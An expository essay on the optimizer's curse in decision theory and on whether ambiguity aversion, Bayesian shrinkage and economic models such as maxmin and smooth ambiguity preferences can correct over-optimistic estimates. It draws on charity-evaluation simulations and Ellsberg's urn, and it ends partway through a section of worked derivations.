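# Ambiguity aversion as a correction for choosing the best of many uncertain estimates

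## Why the best-looking option disappoints, and what ambiguity aversion is

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over otherwise similar options with unknown ones. The two ideas developed separately, the first in the study of how organisations choose projects and the second in thought experiments about bets on coloured balls. Estimates of poorly understood options contain large errors, so these options often rank highest by luck, and an ambiguity-averse chooser rates them lower. Some economists have therefore suggested that ambiguity aversion, which the standard theory of rational choice rules out, may be a sensible response to the errors in one's own estimates.

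### The curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They imagine a decision maker choosing among several options. Each option has a true value, which is the expected value an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. The decision maker has only an estimate of each true value, perhaps from a $50,000 consulting study where the full calculation would cost millions. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that if the analysts repeated the study many times, their estimates for each option would average out to its true value. The decision maker takes the option with the highest estimate.

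Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reprints their simplest case. Three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate equals the true value plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about 2, a figure that Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. These numbers are multiples of the noise's standard deviation, so doubling it doubles the disappointment.

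The proof that the average disappointment can never be negative takes two steps. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value, and let c be the chosen option and b the truly best one. Then

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than b, and the second holds because no option has a higher estimate than c. The last term is the error in the estimate of one fixed option, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. So the first term, the disappointment, averages at least zero. This argument doesn't assume a normal distribution.

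Equal true values are the worst case in one respect, since even perfect estimates could not tell the options apart. Smith and Winkler also tried three options worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ, with the same noise as before. The further apart the options are, the more often the decision maker picks the best one, and the smaller the average disappointment. At a separation of 1.0, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time but is still disappointed by 0.54 standard deviations on average. At a separation of 2.0, the average disappointment is 0.21. The original article gave these averages as 0.22 and 0.05. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* the article (2007) replaced them after a reader, Tim Nieman, alerted the two to an error in their simulation. The uncorrected figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes, and anyone who relies on them will think that the curse fades much faster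 than it does.

Shared errors reduce this disappointment. Suppose two options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the decision maker picks an overestimated option that often. If both estimates rest on the same guess, such as how much oil a field holds, they are too high or too low together, and the average disappointment is zero.

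Others had seen parts of this earlier. Rasmusen (1992) traces the argument in corporate finance to Brown, who noted in 1974 that the measured values of adopted projects look over-optimistic because firms reject projects with low measured values. Smith and Winkler took the idea of "postdecision surprise", the gap between outcome and estimate, from Harrison and March (1984). The best-known related effect is the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it. Thaler (1988) describes 48 classroom auctions of jars each worth $8.00. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

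### A wrong forecast and a wrong choice

Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse lies in the over-optimistic forecast, and that picking the option with the highest estimate may still be a perfectly good choice. In Smith and Winkler's example of three equal options, the forecast is too high by 0.85, but no other choice would have been better.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) makes the distinction exact for experiments that compare treatments. Suppose that treatment A is truly worth 10 and treatment B 8, but a trial estimates A at 12 and B at 13, so the experimenter deploys B. The estimate for B exceeds B's true value by 5 and the true value of the best treatment, A, by 3. The difference of 2 is the regret, which is what the experimenter loses by deploying B instead of A. This relation always holds because the estimate cancels out in the subtraction,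 so regret depends only on which treatment the experimenter picks.

A correction can therefore improve the forecast without improving the choice. Subtracting 3 from both estimates in the example makes the forecast for B much more accurate, but the experimenter still deploys the wrong treatment. In their simulations, Berman and colleagues found no method that was best for every purpose. When the treatments were similar, cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to pick a winner and another to value it, gave the most accurate forecasts. But whenever the treatments differed at all, the uncorrected estimates led to the least regret, because all of the data went into finding the winner.

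In those simulations, outcomes vary equally under each treatment. When some estimates are noisier than others, a correction can and should change the choice. A comment under Muehlhauser's post gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labeled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die and range from 36 to 60. Someone who chooses the box with the highest label gets five fewer coins than they would from the box labeled 50.

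How often this happens depends on the mixture. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator ranking thirty programmes whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. When the errors in all the estimates had a standard deviation of 50, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, but the top programme was truly the best in a narrow majority of runs, and picking it was still the right policy. Then titotal made half of the programmes "speculative", with errors four times as large but true effects drawn from the same distribution. The evaluator then picked a speculative programme 93% of the time, and most of those picks were wrong. Ignoring the speculative programmes would have saved nearly twice as many lives. That last result depends on speculative programmes being no better on average and no more varied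 than the others, and titotal notes that other assumptions would give different answers.

Ambiguity aversion can improve the choice only when some estimates are noisier than others. If all the options are equally uncertain, marking them down by the same amount doesn't change which one looks best, so it can at best correct the forecast of that option's value.

### Ellsberg's urn

Economists speak of risk when the probabilities are known, as with a fair die, and of ambiguity when there is uncertainty about which probabilities are correct. The classic illustration dates from 1961, when Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody reveals. Someone draws one ball at random, and you choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV:

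| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. Each choice looks sensible because the preferred bet has a known chance of winning. Bet I wins with a probability of exactly one third, while bet II's probability could be anywhere between zero and two thirds. Bet IV wins with a probability of exactly two thirds, while bet III's probability could be anywhere between one third and one.

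No single set of probabilities fits both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of red, black and yellow, someone who wants to maximise the chance of $100 and prefers I to II must think that r is greater than b. If they also prefer IV to III, they must think that b + y is greater than r + y, and so that b is greater than r. Changing the prize or the chooser's attitude to risk does not remove the contradiction, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing. Someone who makes both choices treats black and yellow as each having a probability below one third, though together they make up two thirds of the urn.

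The choices also violate what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. Bets I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do III and IV. The payoff for yellow should therefore not affect the choice within either pair, and the two pairs are otherwise identical. Savage proved that anyone who follows this principle and a few others acts as if they assigned probabilities to events. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, a survey of the field, therefore describe the phenomenon as a violation of the idea that such probabilities can represent people's beliefs.

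Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He put the question to colleagues and others under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions". Some, including Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms or said they would. Others, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked him, thought it over and stuck to choices that violated the axioms.

Ellsberg's explanation of these choices is more relevant to the optimizer's curse than the number of people who made them. He thought that people judged how likely each colour was and, separately, how far they could trust that judgement. He took ambiguity to depend on the amount, type and reliability of the information, and on whether it was consistent. In a related problem with two urns, people paid less to bet on an urn of unknown composition than on one with fifty balls of each colour. They were less reluctant, but still reluctant, when they could first draw a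 small, evenly split sample from the unknown urn. A remedy for noisy estimates should likewise become less cautious as evidence accumulates. Ellsberg gives the results of research and development as an example of an ambiguous prospect, and Smith and Winkler use them as an example of something that analysts must estimate with error.

### The case for ambiguity aversion as a remedy

The usual statistical remedy needs a prior, which is what the decision maker believes about an option's value before seeing the estimate. Combining the prior with the estimate gives the posterior, the belief after seeing the estimate. Smith and Winkler recommend choosing the option with the highest posterior average. This approach, which they call "disciplined skepticism", moves each estimate towards the prior average and moves noisier estimates further, an adjustment known as shrinkage.

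Compte and Postlewaite (2012), in *Cautiousness*, a preliminary working paper, object that the remedy requires knowledge that people rarely have. Someone who finds it hard to value one oil field will find it harder still to say how oil field values are distributed and how large their own errors tend to be. But they can learn which of a few simple rules works best. Compte and Postlewaite compare two rules for choosing between an option that is easy to evaluate and one that is hard. The naive rule takes the higher estimate. The cautious rule first deducts a small fixed amount, k, from the estimate of the hard option. Suppose the chooser is indifferent to risk and the easy option is better by d on average, while the true difference between the two varies around d with variance s². With normal distributions, the cautious rule is better if the variance of the estimation error is at least k·s²/d.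 The deduction helps because the chooser takes the hard option when its error happens to be favourable. Compte and Postlewaite suggest that the same kind of caution could produce the Ellsberg choices, since vague prospects are generally harder to evaluate than precise lotteries, and they treat careful bidding in auctions in the same way.

In the strongest version of the argument, an agent that picks the best of many estimates is most exposed to disappointment where its estimates are noisiest. It seldom knows how noisy they are, but it can tell which options it understands poorly. If it habitually marked those options down, it would approximate a correction it cannot calculate. Ambiguity aversion looks irrational in urn experiments, but on this argument it would be good practice nearly everywhere else.

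In Compte and Postlewaite's model, however, the cautious rule loses its advantage if neither option is better on average and the chooser does not mind risk. Ambiguity is also different from estimation noise. Smith and Winkler's three options involve no ambiguity, since the distribution of the noise is given, but the curse still occurs. Two oil projects that rest on the same uncertain estimate of the field's size may be highly ambiguous yet cause no disappointment on average, because they share the error.

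To work as a remedy, ambiguity aversion would have to improve the ranking by demoting options that lead through luck without demoting those that lead on merit. It would also have to lower estimates by the right amount. If all the options are equally good, a flat deduction that makes the forecast for the chosen one accurate when there are two options is far too small when there are thirty. A deduction can just as easily be too large. For example, the charity evaluator GiveWell already multiplies its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence that they raise incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. As titotal points out, a further deduction for the optimizer's curse would partly penalise the same lucky result twice.

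Finally, the correction should not cause other mistakes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only in isolation. Over a series of decisions, they say, the same preferences can lead people to act on sunk costs, turn down information, or drop a plan they thought best at first. People can even end up with a dominated option, one that is never better than some available alternative and is worse in at least one case.

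## The correction that statistical theory calls for

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to choose the option with the highest posterior mean. If the prior is right, no other way of using the same estimates leads to better choices on average. A penalty for poorly understood options is therefore good to the extent that it approximates this correction.

### The shrinkage formula

Suppose that the true values of the options follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². This is the prior. Option i has a true value μᵢ, and its estimate Vᵢ equals μᵢ plus normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σᵢ². A candidate value μ is more plausible the closer it lies to the prior mean and the closer it lies to the estimate. Bayes' rule multiplies the two bell curves, so the posterior density is proportional to

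exp[ −(μ − m)²/2τ² − (Vᵢ − μ)²/2σᵢ² ].

The exponent is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is also a bell curve, and its mean lies where the exponent is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives (m − μ)/τ² + (Vᵢ − μ)/σᵢ² = 0, and solving for μ gives

posterior mean = m + αᵢ(Vᵢ − m), where αᵢ = τ²/(τ² + σᵢ²).

The weight αᵢ lies between 0 and 1. An exact estimate has a weight of 1 and needs no correction. A very noisy one has a weight near 0, so the decision maker should believe roughly what they believed before seeing it.

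Some websites that rank products use a similar formula. GiveWell's essay *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), by the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, gives the example of BeerAdvocate, which ranks beers by users' reviews. In effect, the site adds ten average reviews, each scoring 3.66, to every beer's own. A beer with one five-star review therefore scores 3.78, and a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88. The weight on a beer's own average is v/(v + 10) after v reviews. The normal formula gives the same weight if the noise in one review has ten times the variance of the true differences between beers. Karnofsky points out that the site offers no formal justification for the number ten. He believes it used to be higher, and that the rankings changed dramatically when the site lowered it.

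*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short, step-by-step proof that this correction removes the bias. The decision maker has all the estimates when choosing, and each option's posterior mean is, by definition, the average of its true value given those estimates. The estimates also determine which option has the highest posterior mean. So whatever the estimates are, the chosen option is worth its posterior mean on average, and the average disappointment is zero. The raw estimates are unbiased only given a fixed true value, which the decision maker doesn't know when choosing. Smith and Winkler call this distinction a matter of "proper conditioning".

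The same reasoning shows that the correction improves choices. Given the estimates, each option is worth its posterior mean on average, and the corrected rule picks the option with the highest posterior mean. The option with the highest raw estimate can't have a higher one. So the corrected rule does better on average than picking the highest raw estimate, unless the two rules always agree.

The formula doesn't include the number of options, even though the curse grows with that number. More options tend to produce a higher top estimate, and shrinkage takes more off a higher estimate. If m = 0, τ = 100 and σ = 50, then α is 0.8. With thirty options, the highest estimate averages about 228, and the option it belongs to is worth about 183 on average. With a thousand options, the figures are 362 and 290. The average overestimate grows from 45 to 72, but multiplying the highest estimate by 0.8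 removes it in both cases.

### When the correction changes the choice

If all the options have the same prior and the same amount of noise, they have the same weight. Shrinkage then moves every estimate the same proportion of the way towards m and leaves their order unchanged. If the noise is normal, the order stays the same whatever the shape of the prior, because the posterior mean rises with the estimate. (Its slope is the posterior variance divided by σ², which cannot be negative.) A decision maker can therefore choose well by picking the highest estimate, without knowing m or τ.

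Unequal noise can reverse the order. In titotal's charity simulation, m is 0 and τ is 100 lives per million dollars. The noise has a standard deviation of 50 for ordinary, "grounded" programmes and 200 for speculative ones, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2:

| Programme | Noise (σ) | Weight (α) | Estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 50 | 0.8 | 150 | 120 |
| Speculative | 200 | 0.2 | 400 | 80 |
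| Grounded | 50 | 0.8 | −150 | −120 |
| Speculative | 200 | 0.2 | −150 | −30 |

The speculative programme, with an estimate of 400, is a worse bet than the grounded one, with an estimate of 150. It would need an estimate of 600 to be equally good.

A fixed penalty for being speculative cannot reproduce this correction, because the deduction grows with the estimate. It is 320 lives for a speculative programme with an estimate of 400, but only 40 for one with an estimate of 50. The weight also depends on the ratio between the spread of the errors and the spread of the true effects, as titotal stresses, and not on the noise alone. If the true effects of speculative programmes had a standard deviation of 400, their weight would also be 0.8, and the one with an estimate of 400 would rightly rank ahead. People may understand a field poorly precisely because its projects differ enormously, and in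 such a field a high estimate is good evidence despite the noise.

The bottom two rows of the table show a harder problem for ambiguity aversion. Shrinkage raises estimates that are below the prior mean, and it raises the noisy ones most. Toby Ord of Giving What We Can, which also recommends charities, said in a comment on the GiveWell essay that he would adjust a below-average estimate upwards. When a grounded and a speculative programme both have an estimate of −150, the speculative one is the better bet because its estimate is less reliable. Someone who marks down poorly understood options whatever their estimates will wrongly choose the grounded one. This seldom matters in a large field, where the leader almost always has an above-average estimate. Thirty independent estimates all fall below the prior mean only about once in a billion times. But two estimates both do so a quarter of the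 time, so the problem matters when there are only two options.

When titotal applied these weights to fifteen grounded and fifteen speculative programmes, the evaluator picked a grounded one 90% of the time instead of 7%. The evaluator chose correctly between the best-looking grounded programme and the best-looking speculative one 75% of the time, up from about 30%. Using the weights also saved more lives than ignoring speculative programmes, because the evaluator still chose a speculative programme when the estimate for it was high enough.

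### Variations on the simulation

If all thirty programmes are speculative, the top estimate is about 350 lives too high. An evaluator could correct it by lowering every estimate by that amount, but even the best programme typically saves only about 200 lives. The evaluator would then underestimate any given programme roughly 95% of the time and would still pick the same one.

The noise itself does far more harm than the bad forecast. The chosen programme typically saves 181 lives per million dollars when the errors have a standard deviation of 50, but only 85 when the standard deviation is 200. A donor with $100 million and the noisier estimates would gain by spending up to $53 million on research that reduced the standard deviation to 50. Shrinkage can't make up for this loss, because when the estimates are all equally noisy, it picks the same programme as the raw estimates do.

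The curse also arises when uncertainty rises gradually across programmes, without a sharp division between grounded and speculative ones. If the standard deviation of the errors rises in even steps from 1 to 200, the top estimate is typically 321 lives, while that programme's true effect is 111. Errors that all the estimates share don't change the ranking, and an evaluator who treats these errors as independent will correct too much, as titotal warns.

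As the evaluator spreads the money over more programmes, the overestimate falls, but so does the number of lives saved. The programmes in second and third place also owe part of their rank to luck. A small portfolio helped in a version of the model where one programme was ten times as noisy as the rest and the evaluator didn't know it, but not when the noise rose in even steps across the programmes.

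The shape of the prior can matter more than any of this. If a few programmes are vastly better than the rest, the top estimate usually belongs to one of them, and the overestimate nearly disappears. The normal formula can then go badly wrong. It reduces a speculative programme's estimate of 1,000 to 200. But suppose there is a 1% chance that the programme belongs to an exceptional class, whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1,000. An ordinary programme would so rarely produce an estimate of 1,000 that the probability that this one is exceptional rises to about 97%, and the posterior mean rises to about 937. Extreme errors, by contrast, make the curse worse. Judging a single spectacular estimate therefore requires knowing whether spectacular programmes are more common than spectacular mistakes, and there are usually few past cases to go by.

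### When the highest estimate is a bad sign

In these examples, the evaluator can tell which programmes are speculative. When the evaluator can't, a very high estimate is itself evidence of noise. Suppose that the errors have a standard deviation of 50 for half of the programmes and 400 for the other half, and the evaluator can't tell the halves apart. A programme with an estimate of 180 could easily come from either half, and the average true effect of such programmes is about 81 lives. A programme with an estimate of 400 almost certainly comes from the noisy half, and the average true effect is about 26. So the programme at the top of the list can have a lower expected true effect than one well below it. A drop this large requires a large difference in noise. With standard deviations of 50 and 200, the expected true effect falls only from 86 lives at an estimate of 225 to 80 at an estimate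 of 340, and then rises again.

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published a model in 2012 in which top performers likewise do not have the highest expected merit. *A normative theory of luck* compares it with two earlier models by James March. In March's 1977 model, competition has already removed the unskilled, so the remaining differences are mostly luck. In his 1991 model, winners tend to be people who took excessive risks. Expected merit levels off above a certain level of performance in both of March's models, but in Denrell and Liu's it can fall. This is because exceptional success tends to occur where early success strongly reinforces itself, and there early luck can outweigh merit.

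In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens found a similar reversal in a simpler setting, where performance in each period is skill plus noise. As selection continues, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall, even though skill is unrelated to willingness to take risks.

These cases favour some form of ambiguity aversion. Even an evaluator who can only sort the programmes into well understood and poorly understood ones avoids the reversal, because within each group a higher estimate always means a higher expected value. But the evaluator still has to decide how much to mark down the estimates in the poorly understood group.

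### Karnofsky's case for discounting weak evidence

Karnofsky wrote his essay against people who ranked charities by explicit formulas full of guesses, and who defended the results by saying that the guesses were as likely to be too low as too high. He argued that this method ranks a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars above one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. It also implies that someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should let the child drown if they guess wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. The method also gives charities a reason to hide evidence, because donors who rank them only by their estimated value do not penalise them for it.

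His formal argument concerns "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens some enormous harm unless you hand over a few dollars. Suppose the prior for an action's value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims the action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The claim then gets a weight of 1/(1 + X²), so the posterior mean is X/(1 + X²). A claim of 1 gives a posterior mean of 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01. Above 1, a larger claim should therefore lead to a lower estimate of the action's value.

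With an ad hoc discount, by contrast, someone who thinks the estimate has a 99.99% chance of being worthless still values the action at 0.0001X, and a large enough X will outweigh any discount of this kind. Karnofsky also criticises people who multiply optimistic estimates by 1%, 10% or 20% without asking whether the cut fits how weak the estimate is, how strong the prior is and how far apart they are. The same question applies to any model of ambiguity aversion that imposes a penalty.

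Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but rejected the normal prior for Pascal's mugging. The objection is serious because the conclusion that larger claims count for less depends on both the prior's thin tails and the assumption that the error grows in proportion to the claim. The example of the exceptional class shows that even a small chance of extreme true values can keep a large estimate credible.

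Ord and other commenters also pointed out that the argument is an objection to calculating expected value from raw estimates, not to maximising it. In Karnofsky's formal model, his preference for well-supported charities comes entirely from the prior, although it looks like ambiguity aversion. A donor who follows that model ranks charities by their posterior means, and so is indifferent between a well-understood and a poorly understood charity with the same posterior mean. An ambiguity-averse donor would still prefer the well-understood one, and so risks penalising the other charity twice for its weak evidence.

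Karnofsky doubted that anyone could usually make the adjustment by formula. The prior for a deworming charity could come from other deworming charities, health charities or charities in general, and nobody had the figures for any of these groups. David Barry, another commenter, showed how much this choice matters. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it came from the top 5% of programmes. If the middle 95% of programmes differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, the prior expectation is about $260 per life. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, it is about $4,500. Karnofsky preferred to rely on an intuitive prior and open it to criticism. He also gave more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis supported, since independent errors partly cancel out.

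### The missing prior

Christian Smith, who had been responsible for GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, thought that this still gave the formula too much credit. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, he accepts that the Bayesian correction may work very well for an organisation with plenty of data on both its predictions and the values it later measured. Most philanthropy has no such data, because nobody has rigorously measured the effects of most programmes and many of the causes are new. He borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman for a neat solution that requires something harder to get than an answer to the original problem. He argues that assuming all outcomes are equally likely doesn't help, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". He also doesn't regard Karnofsky's intuitions as a prior, since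 anyone who could describe a prior could put it into the formula. Ben-Haim also asks where the distributions are supposed to come from, and turns to methods that don't need them.

A wrong prior can change the choice in the main example. With τ = 100, the grounded programme is expected to save 120 lives and the speculative one 80. But an evaluator who believes that τ is greater than about 141 will choose the speculative one. So will an evaluator who has τ right but believes that the average programme saves more than 67 lives, when the true average is zero. Experts could easily disagree by that much. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that the guarantee of zero average disappointment fails if the decision maker's prior differs from the actual distribution of true values. People who feel ignorant tend to choose priors that are too wide, and so shrink their estimates too little.

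Defenders of the correction reply that a prior can't really be avoided. Taking estimates at face value gives the same ranking as using an infinitely wide prior, which is a strong and usually absurd assumption about how good charities can be. Karnofsky similarly argued that even the few actions whose results a person has seen are some guide to what is normal, and that a vague prior can still matter a great deal when the estimate is vaguer. This is a good reply to anyone who would use the raw estimates, but it doesn't answer Christian Smith, who would rather consult experts, compare several models and distrust any programme that looks good in only one of them.

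Another reply is that the options themselves contain information about the prior. In a hierarchical model, the decision maker treats m and τ as unknown, gives them their own prior, and learns about them from all the estimates. Each estimate then shrinks towards a blend of the decision maker's initial guess at the mean and the average of the estimates. Smith and Winkler proposed this, as did Andrew Gelman and two colleagues, who were working independently on decision trees, as Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse*.

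The variance of the estimates is the sum of the true variance and the noise variance, so subtracting the noise variance gives an estimate of τ². Thirty grounded programmes should produce estimates with a variance of around 12,500. Subtracting the noise variance of 2,500 leaves 10,000, the correct value of τ². The standard error is about 3,300, so the method gives a rough but useful answer. Thirty speculative programmes should produce estimates with a variance of around 50,000. Subtracting the noise variance of 40,000 again leaves 10,000, but the standard error is now about 13,000, so it is barely possible to distinguish large true differences from none. It would take around 465 speculative programmes to match the precision of thirty grounded ones.

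The calculation also requires the noise variance, which the evaluator may not know either. If the standard deviation of the errors were 224 instead of 200, noise alone would account for all of the variation in the speculative estimates. titotal points out that evaluators only see true differences and errors mixed together, and that where good data could separate the two, the uncertainty is usually small. An evaluator could use the τ of the grounded programmes, but that assumes speculative programmes are equally varied, which is in dispute.

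Critics say that a hierarchical model only moves the problem up a level, and they are partly right. The model replaces a guess about the average programme with guesses about which programmes are comparable and how noisy each estimate is. These guesses may be easier to check, for example by asking two teams to estimate the same programme independently, but comparing their estimates reveals only the errors the teams do not share.

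Restricting the options can also avoid much of the problem. GiveWell runs a fund limited to programmes with extensive evidence from randomised controlled trials, and titotal thinks this sidesteps most of the concerns about the curse. The equal-noise result explains why, since the raw ranking of programmes with similar noise and a common prior is right whatever the values of m and τ. But the fund can never support a speculative programme, however good it is.

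### Dawid's selection paradox

With a known prior, the estimate of 400 for a speculative programme shrinks to 80 whether the evaluator picked the programme at random or because it ranked first out of a thousand. Many statisticians find this hard to accept because they learn to distrust results selected for being extreme. The statistician Philip Dawid discussed the puzzle in 1994, and it is often called Dawid's selection paradox.

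*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) resolves the paradox by recasting the problem as a hierarchical model. If m and τ are known, and the true values and errors are independent, then the results for other treatments contain no information about any given treatment. Selection therefore makes no difference if the evaluator uses the right prior. *Dawid’s Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) contrasts this case with repeated samples from the same treatment, where one result does contain information about the next.

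If m is unknown, the other results do matter. If the other programmes' estimates average 0, the estimate of 400 should shrink to roughly 80. If they average 300, it should shrink only to about 320. Learning that 400 was the highest of thirty estimates is then a reason to lower one's guess about m, because the other twenty-nine were lower. According to Senn, a prior on the prior partly restores the intuition that selection should matter.

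But the recasting also exposes what the 2008 article calls "a disturbing dependence of inference on prior specification". Two evaluators with the same estimates can reach different conclusions about whether selection matters, depending on whether they treat the prior as known or as something to learn. Choosing a wide prior doesn't remove this dependence. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, observes that a prior may be vague about the effect of one drug but "infinitely informative" about itself. A normal distribution with a stated mean and variance specifies exactly how the true effects of thousands of drugs would be distributed, and checking that would require knowing the true effects of dozens, hundreds or even thousands of them. Anyone who doubts the distribution has to add another level to the model. Senn cites the statistician Jack Good's warning that doing this honestly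 is harder than many people suppose.

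## What the economic models of ambiguity aversion do to a noisy estimate

Shrinkage requires a prior, and an evaluator of speculative programmes may not have a reliable one. Economists have developed several models of choice for agents who can't settle on a single probability distribution. In each model, an option's score falls as its probabilities become less clear. For ambiguity aversion to work as a remedy, this fall would have to resemble shrinkage's correction.

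### Maxmin and Choquet expected utility

Experts often disagree about a probability without any of them being plainly wrong. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, a survey of the field by Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), gives the example of John, a 70-year-old smoker who looks up his ten-year risk of heart disease. Five online calculators give estimates between 25% and 53%. It would be arbitrary for John to adopt one of these numbers as his belief, and Gilboa and Marinacci think it more rational for him to admit that he doesn't know.

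Maxmin expected utility lets him keep the whole range. In this model, which comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, the agent has a set C of probability distributions and ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over the set:

score = min over P in C of E_P[u].

In Ellsberg's urn, the worst case for a bet on black is that there are no black balls, and the worst case for a bet on red or yellow is that there are no yellow ones. A maxmin agent therefore prefers the bets with known probabilities and makes both of the usual choices.

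The set C may leave out distributions that the evidence allows. Gilboa and Marinacci stress that it reflects both information and taste, so a small set may mean that the agent knows a lot or that ignorance doesn't bother them. But the right correction for the optimizer's curse depends on how noisy the estimate is, not on how the agent feels about noise.

Choquet expected utility, which Schmeidler published in the same year, replaces probabilities with "capacities" that need not add up. An agent might give black and yellow a capacity of one sixth each, but "black or yellow" a capacity of two thirds. The separate capacities sum to less than the combined one, which represents the agent's lack of confidence. To value an option, the agent orders its outcomes from best to worst and weights each by how much the capacity rises when its event is added to those with better outcomes. If the capacities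 are convex, meaning roughly that events gain weight when combined, the result is the same as maxmin over a particular set of distributions. Conclusions about maxmin therefore also apply to these agents.

### The smooth model

Gilboa and Marinacci concede that judging an option only by its worst case can seem "almost paranoid". The smooth ambiguity model, from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, takes all the distributions into account. The agent has a belief about which distribution is correct, calculates the option's expected utility U under each one, and averages a function φ of the results:

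score = E[φ(U)].

If φ is a straight line, the agent maximises expected utility. If φ is concave, an unfavourable distribution lowers an option's score by more than an equally favourable one raises it. Suppose an agent thinks Ellsberg's urn is equally likely to hold 0 or 60 black balls. A bet on black then has the same overall chance of winning as a bet on red. But if φ is the square root and winning has a utility of 1, the bet on black scores 0.41 and the bet on red scores 0.58.

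The model separates ambiguity, which is in the agent's beliefs, from the agent's attitude to ambiguity, which φ represents. Klibanoff and colleagues see this separation as a key advantage. Their 2002 working paper of the same title gives the example of a manager whose experts report different probabilities of success and who trusts some of them more than others. Another example is a forecaster whose data give a 95% confidence interval for a model's parameters.

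*Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) later derived the smooth model from axioms about choices alone, with special attention to agents who believe that enough data would reveal the correct distribution. Smith and Winkler's decision maker is in a similar position, since unlimited analysis would reveal each option's true value.

In the smooth model, the agent needs a belief about which distribution is correct as well as the list of candidates that maxmin requires. Gilboa and Marinacci point out that this belief may be hard to supply. But the model is easy to work with, especially when φ(x) = −e^(−λx)/λ, where λ measures a constant degree of ambiguity aversion. As λ approaches zero, the agent becomes an ordinary expected utility maximiser, and as λ grows without limit, the agent's choices approach maxmin over every distribution the agent considers possible.

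### Multiplier preferences and misspecification

The macroeconomists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from an agent who has a single model, the reference distribution Q, but suspects that it is only an approximation. Their multiplier preferences rank an option by

score = min over all P of { E_P[u] + θR(P‖Q) }.

Here R is relative entropy, which is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as they diverge. The penalty θR keeps the agent from worrying about very implausible distributions, and a smaller θ means a greater fear that the model is wrong. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini generalised this in 2006 to any convex penalty and called the result variational preferences. Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside C and infinite outside it.

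*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with several scientifically motivated models, such as rival climate models, who thinks all of them are wrong. The agent considers every distribution but penalizes each one for its distance from the nearest of these models. This gives multiplier preferences when there is only one model and the distance is relative entropy, and maxmin over the models when the agent does not fear misspecification.

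*Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, an online chapter on the same theories, separates doubts about the prior from doubts about the model that links the unknown quantity to the data. In charity evaluation, the first are doubts about how much programmes truly differ, and the second are doubts about whether the errors are as large as the analysts believe. An agent can have either doubt without the other, and the chapter gives each its own penalty.

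### Worked derivations: the score of a noisy estimate

Economists didn't design these models for the optimizer's curse, so the scores below are derived from the models' definitions. Suppose utility is the number of lives saved. The agent has no prior and takes the estimate at face value, believing that the option's true value μ follows a normal distribution with mean V and variance σ². Each possible μ stands for one distribution under which the option is worth μ.

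**Maxmin.** A normal distribution has no lowest value, so the agent has to limit the set. If the agent considers only values within k standard errors of the estimate, the lowest is

V − kσ.

This is the lower confidence bound rule. A k of about 2 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval.

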